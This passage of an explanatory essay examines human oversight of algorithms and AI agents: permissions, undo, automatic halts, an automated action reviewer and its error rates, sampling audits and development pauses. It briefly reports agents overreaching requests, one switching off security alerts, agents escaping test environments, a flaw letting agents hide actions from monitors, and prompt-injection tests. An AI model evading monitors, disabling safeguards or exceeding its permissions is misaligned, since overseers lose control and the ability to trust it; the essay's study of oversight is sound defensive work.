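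The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In late 2025, more than 150 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, while the United States and Russia voted against it. By autumn 2026 the talks had produced draft wording but no binding treaty, and the expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November.

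California took a narrower approach in September 2026 with a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a rule is easier to test than one about appropriate judgement, because it only requires checking whether a person took part. Its effect depends on how much that person has to do, since a manager could click "confirm" on a list of 50 names without thinking about any of them.

An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, tried to address this problem by requiring a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information when an employer relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone. This would have given the reviewer something to compare with the software's output, as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County had.

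### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that such policies can do harm even when officials follow them. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and found three approaches. Some policies prohibit decisions made solely by software, a rule that an agency can satisfy by adding an official who approves everything. Others emphasize the official's freedom to disagree with the software, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All three depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests they cannot.

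He also objects that the rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. If an algorithm is too inaccurate or unfair to make a decision, adding someone who cannot reliably correct it does not solve the problem. But the agency can now point to a safeguard, and the public may stop asking whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default answer in current US rules for AI in government, including the White House's national policy framework.

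Green gives the example of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to prison with the help of a commercial risk score. Loomis objected that he could not examine how the company calculated it. In 2016, the state's supreme court allowed courts to use such scores, partly because judges remained free to disagree with them. It also required written warnings about the scores' limitations. The court therefore relied on the judge's discretion to make up for a calculation that neither the judge nor the defendant could inspect.

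Blame can also move to the people who use the software. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition matched his driving licence photo to a shop's security video. Under police rules, a match was a lead to investigate, so the police chief could blame the arrest on poor detective work. The detectives did make mistakes, but the department had chosen to give them a tool that produced convincing false leads.

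Green proposes that a government agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could then use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would move the main decision to a point where people have time to study the system. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School (2025), where he teaches. He does not want to abandon human oversight or ban all government algorithms.

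His proposal has drawbacks. A public review takes time, and the algorithm may change afterwards. Oversight that works in a trial may not work in a busy office. People in the Allegheny study did sometimes notice errors, so an agency that demanded too much proof might reject a useful combination of person and software. But his central criticism is that agencies assume oversight works without measuring it, and that holds even if some overseers succeed.

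### What a named person can still do

Catching errors is only one reason to keep a person involved in a decision. Suppose a program wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people, and the official who reviews its refusals catches only 10 of the mistakes. If 40 of the other 90 people appeal, and a second official reverses 30 of those refusals, the appeals correct three times as many mistakes as the first review. The second official can do better without being more skilled, because the applicants have identified the doubtful cases and supplied documents the program never had.

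EU data protection law already contains a version of this idea. It allows some significant decisions to be based solely on automated processing under a contract or with the person's consent, but that person then has the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These rights would be useful even if nobody could detect a wrong output by looking at it. They would not help the 50 people in the example who never appeal, so an agency would still need to test the program itself.

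A named person can also answer for a decision. Tate and Yang point out that the law treats generative AI tools as property, which cannot have duties. A court can require an official to explain why an applicant lost benefits, and an employer can dismiss an official who ignored the evidence. These consequences give officials a reason to demand a better program if they have some influence over it. A junior clerk without that influence is more likely to become a moral crumple zone. Accountability therefore works best when the named person is senior enough to withdraw the system, and in Uber's case that would have been someone outside the car.

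The third reason is that a person can refuse. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly. An official may likewise refuse an order that a machine would carry out without objection, such as an order to cut off benefits for a whole group of people without legal grounds. Such refusals may be rare, and an official can also refuse for bad reasons, but they are impossible if no person is involved in the decision.

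This reply does not justify the rules that Green criticizes in their present form, because a right of appeal is worthless if the official hearing it has 18 seconds and no power to change the result. It also does not justify treating an official's signature as evidence that the program works. An agency can keep the official for appeals and still be required to prove that the program is accurate enough before using it.

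## Ways to keep control without reviewing every action

A person who cannot review every action can still decide which actions the machine can take, what happens to doubtful ones and how fast the machine acts. The table lists the main arrangements and shows which of an overseer's four needs (time, attention, understanding and authority) each one makes easier to meet.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | What the machine enforces | Need it relieves | What it leaves open |
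|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What the agent may touch | Refuses everything else | Time, attention | Harm inside the permitted area |
| Undo | What must stay recoverable, and for how long | Keeps copies and restores them | Time | Effects outside the system |
| Plan approval | The goal and the method | Nothing, unless software compares actions with the plan | Attention | Departures from the plan |
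| Automatic halt | The threshold | Stops when a reading crosses it | Time, authority | Harm below the threshold, and harm from stopping |
| Automated reviewer | The rules for blocking | Checks each action before it runs | Time, attention | Missed actions and shared blind spots |
| Sampling audit | The sample size and what counts as a fault | Keeps records and draws the sample | Time, attention | Rare harmful acts |
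| Friction, rotation and practice | When people must think or work unaided | Holds an action until the person has answered | Attention, understanding | Cost, and users' dislike |
| Slower development | How long to wait | Usually nothing | Time, understanding | Rivals who don't wait |

### Permissions and undo

A company can prevent an agent from deleting its customer database by giving it a login that can read the database but not change it. Unlike an instruction not to delete the database, this restriction works even if the agent doesn't follow instructions, however fast it acts and whether or not anyone is watching. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, meaning that each user or program gets only the access its task requires.

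Limits can also apply to quantity. Passi and Singh include budgets for computing time and for the number of tool uses. If an agent uses a tool every three seconds, a budget of 200 uses stops it after ten minutes, even if no one is watching.

Claude Code's auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, sorts actions by how much damage they can do. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. Shell commands and anything outside the folder go to the reviewer, unless the user has written a narrow rule allowing them. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that lets any Python program run, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

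Users can also forbid some actions or require approval for them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a page on Anthropic's website, reports that engineers at Nuro forbid commands that delete a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let the agent send messages to other people without his approval.

Permissions can prevent only the dangers that someone has foreseen. A read-only login would not stop an agent from copying customers' addresses into a public file. Closed environments also need upkeep, because each new capability has to be configured, and they can have security flaws. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, that let them move between systems and reach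 the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

The ability to undo an agent's actions gives people more time to correct a mistake, though it doesn't prevent one. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), an AI safety report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats undoing actions as part of being able to interrupt an agent. It describes a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into chunks that a person can undo as a unit. Grouping matters because a partial undo can be worse than none. If an agent changes 40 settings to move a website to a new server, restoring only 39 may leave a site that works on neither server.

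Undo also can't reverse effects outside the system. If an agent sets a price too low on Monday and 300 customers buy on Tuesday, restoring the price on Wednesday doesn't cancel their orders. Nobody can unsend a leaked password either, so an employer should forbid actions that can't be undone or hold them until a person approves them.

### Approving the plan instead of the steps

Suppose a task takes 120 actions, three of which are irreversible. Approving every action at 30 seconds each takes an hour. If the user instead approves the plan and then the three irreversible actions, they make only four decisions, which take 40 minutes in total even at ten minutes each. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands.

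Bengio and colleagues recommend structured oversight, in which people make decisions at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite a Singapore government framework with four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. They also describe products that offer more than a choice to approve or reject. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets a person edit a proposed action. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

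An approved plan restrains an agent only if something checks the agent's actions against it, and agents often revise their plans as they work. A designer can partly enforce the plan by turning it into permissions. If the plan is to edit the billing folder and run the tests, the software can allow those two things and ask the user again before anything else. These permissions would not catch a bad edit in the billing folder, and a user who doesn't understand billing may approve a bad plan to begin with.

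### Halts at machine speed

On 6 May 2010, in what is now called the Flash Crash, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The joint report of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces the crash to the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor's program began selling 75,000 contracts at a pace set by the volume of trading, regardless of price. Other traders' programs were passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the large investor's program sold faster.

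In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 p.m., the price fell by more than 5%. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, because the next trades would have pushed the price beyond a set range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out the cause, but it helped because it broke the cycle and gave buyers time to return. People had chosen the threshold that triggered it long before, when they had time to think, and the software applied it faster than anyone could have pressed a button.

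The same afternoon showed the danger of pausing automated trading. Many trading firms had built pauses into their programs so that staff could assess the market before trading resumed. So many programs paused together that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a cent a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Regulators then introduced a five-minute pause in trading a large company's shares if their price moved by 10% within five minutes, which is long enough for a person to read the news and check whether a program has gone wrong.

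OpenAI adopted a slower way to halt training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automated systems monitor the runs, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

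In June, the people on call received an alert and let the run continue. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop it. But the two intervals add up to an hour, and an agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions in that time. Staff who wrongly dismiss an alert will also still let the run continue.

Operators can restrict an agent without shutting it down completely. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework that first slows an agent's use of tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and shuts it down only in critical cases. They also recommend building these controls outside the agent's reach, because an agent can disable safeguards it has access to, as one did in October when it switched off OpenAI's security alerts.

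### A second machine as reviewer

Permissions cannot settle every case, because the same command may be right for one task and wrong for another. Auto mode passes such cases to an automated reviewer, whose design Anthropic described in March 2026. Before an action runs, the reviewer compares it with a set of rules and with the user's request. If a user writes "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server, the reviewer should block the command, since the user may have meant only the local copies.

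The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and the contents because they may include hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, putting both back made the reviewer worse at catching overreaching actions. When the user's messages were removed as well, the reviewer missed even fewer of these actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested.

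The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons through only the actions the filter flagged. Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate on the 10,000 actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
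| Miss rate on the 52 overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |

To see what these rates mean in use, suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions overreach. Anthropic does not give the true proportion.

| Per 10,000 actions | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Overreaching actions let through | 0.7 | 1.7 |
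| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

The slower check prevents about 809 false alarms but lets through one more overreaching action. If each false alarm took a person a minute to review, that would save 13 and a half hours. The time saved would justify losing a scratch file, but it wouldn't come close to justifying the loss of the customer database. Even with both stages, five out of six blocks are mistaken, because harmless actions are so common.

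The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because its cases came from actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. The rate cannot be compared with the reviewer's score in the 1,053-tester study because that study used different commands.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request. The agent tried to overwrite the shared history of the code, and the reviewer treated the request as permission. People make this mistake too, but they can ask the user what the request meant.

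When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands control back to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Without this limit, an agent could keep retrying until a harmful action got through. If each attempt at the same harmful result had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time, and within 20 attempts almost always. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a reviewer that blocks a command once will probably block a similar one, but unlimited retries would still weaken the check.

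The reviewer saves people time and attention, but it also leaves them with longer runs to understand afterwards. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

### Who checks the reviewer

An automated reviewer is most useful when its mistakes differ from the agent's. In March, Anthropic's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents it checked. Models with similar training may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Hiding the agent's explanation from the reviewer prevents persuasion, but it doesn't prevent this shared misunderstanding. The 52 test cases include some of these errors, but they cannot include any that the agent, the reviewer and the employee all missed. Anthropic's account does not compare its reviewer with one from another developer, which would be one way to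 measure the problem.

Outsiders can look for weaknesses the builder missed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got past the reviewer. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it would have missed before the changes, and missed about 2% of those it would have caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

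Another test that Anthropic commissioned gives little evidence about how well the reviewer works, because almost no attacks succeeded even without it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the reviewer.

Fixes also need checking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

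### Auditing a sample

People can also check a reviewer, or an agent, by reading a random sample of its actions. If a share *f* of all actions has some fault, the probability that a sample of *n* actions contains at least one faulty action is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of actions are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing the sample takes ten hours at two minutes an action. A sample of 300 works about as well for ten million actions as for ten thousand, so reviewers don't have more to read as the machines get faster.

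Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults.

| What is wrong | Chance that a sample of 300 includes it |
|---|---|
| 1% of actions share a fault | 95% |
| 0.1% of actions share a fault | 26% |
| One harmful act among 10,000 | 3% |

The chance of seeing a single harmful act rises only in proportion to the share of actions read, so an auditor who reads 5% of all actions has a 5% chance of seeing it. The auditor must also recognize the fault. An auditor who recognizes 70% of faulty actions and reads a sample of 300 has an 88% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of actions.

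An auditor can do better by reading all the most dangerous actions and sampling the rest. If 80 of 10,000 actions are irreversible, the auditor can read those 80 and a random 220 of the others. The auditor will then read any harmful action among the 80, and will still have an 89% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of the others. The random sample is necessary because the sorting may miss some dangerous actions.

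The same arithmetic applies to *graduated autonomy*, the proposal in the Singapore Consensus to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. If 300 sampled actions contain no fault, an employer can be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. The same confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 faultless actions. A new version of the model may make the old record irrelevant.

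An audit happens after the agent has acted, so it suits actions that people can undo and faults that will recur. Auditors need records that the agent cannot alter, and the authority to act on what they find. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords or require it to redo the work. Otherwise an auditor who finds a fault may spend days looking for someone who is allowed to fix it.

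### Keeping the overseer able to judge

Every arrangement described so far leaves some decisions to a person, who may be tired or out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, several of which deliberately slow the work. Reviewers might have to write down their judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as which assumption their approval rests on. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would also bar anyone who benefits from the output's approval from approving it.

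*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no trial of these remedies. Experiments on other tasks support some of them.

| Remedy | Need it serves | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Attention | An experiment with AI advice on meals |
| Breaks | Attention | Mackworth's pointer experiments |
| Planted errors | Attention | The 1,053-tester study, which measured catches but did not try to raise them |
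| Rotation between tasks | Attention | No trial with agents in the paper |
| Regular practice without AI | Understanding | No trial with agents in the paper |
| Separating users from approvers | Authority, motive | No trial with agents in the paper |

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published the experiment in the first row in 2021. It involved 199 people. Designs that made participants think before accepting the AI's advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses features by customer satisfaction would probably remove them.

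Adding friction to every prompt would bring back the fatigue it is meant to prevent, so permissions or an automated reviewer must first remove the routine cases. A programmer who codes without AI for half a day a week to stay in practice uses a tenth of the working week, and the employer may see no benefit until the agent fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors and recording how quickly people approve things, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve their scores. For example, an employee who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the review window open while doing something else.

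The Singapore Consensus has broader backing than Mitchell and colleagues' proposals, but expert agreement isn't trial evidence either. Its section on human oversight mostly collects rules and practices from governments and companies. Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence behind their principles varies considerably, and call for research on how well oversight works in real use.

### Slowing the machine

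Wiener wanted people's understanding to develop as fast as their machines. When it can't keep up, people can slow the machines down. For example, a firm might wait 24 hours before releasing each payment an agent makes, so that somebody can cancel it. In 2026, AI companies did something similar with the development of the models themselves.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Position at the end of November 2026 |
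|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and scoring) on models meant for release | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI, from September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |
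| Anthropic, after each advance | Use of a new frontier model in research on its successors | 14 days | In force as an experiment |

OpenAI used the September pause for the break-out tests that exposed the flaws in its environments. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. These figures measure the company's effort, but not how much safer its next model will be.

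In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including one that would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except in safety work.

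A waiting period helps only if it is longer than people take to find a problem. OpenAI took up to 55 days to record its agent's access to the Medicare portal. A 14-day wait would have ended long before that, and a 60-day wait would barely have covered it.

The delays are also short compared with the time saved by faster development. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If work that took 52 weeks now takes 26, stopping completely for six weeks raises the total to 32, still 20 weeks less than before.

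Amodei's September essay also proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with continuing access like an employee's. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would see a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments and could publish what they found, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the firm they assess.

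OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

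Evaluators can help the public better understand what a company is doing, but access alone does not let them stop a training run. Amodei's November proposals would let regulators block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

Pauses are expensive. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, and its monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by an estimated 20%. Delays do more harm to a company when its competitors are close. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two six-week delays would use up nearly all of a company's three-month lead if its rivals kept going. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

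Critics also doubt that Anthropic can both lead the race and slow it down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company racing to set a good example pushes others to race as well. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, discusses a list of the company's actions that work against slowing the race, including $500 billion in computing deals and the end of its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.

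The main argument for requiring pauses by law, rather than leaving them voluntary, is that no company loses its lead if all of them wait equally long. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and lets the established companies write the rules. A regulator could misuse the power to stop a training run, or fail to use it, but the alternative is to leave it with companies that lose money whenever they use it.

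A national law would not bind foreign rivals. Amodei wants governments to coordinate with China, and accepts that any agreement must address the risk of secret violations. His November essay gives no specific capability thresholds at which a regulator should step in, and the 60-to-90-day wait is still a proposal.
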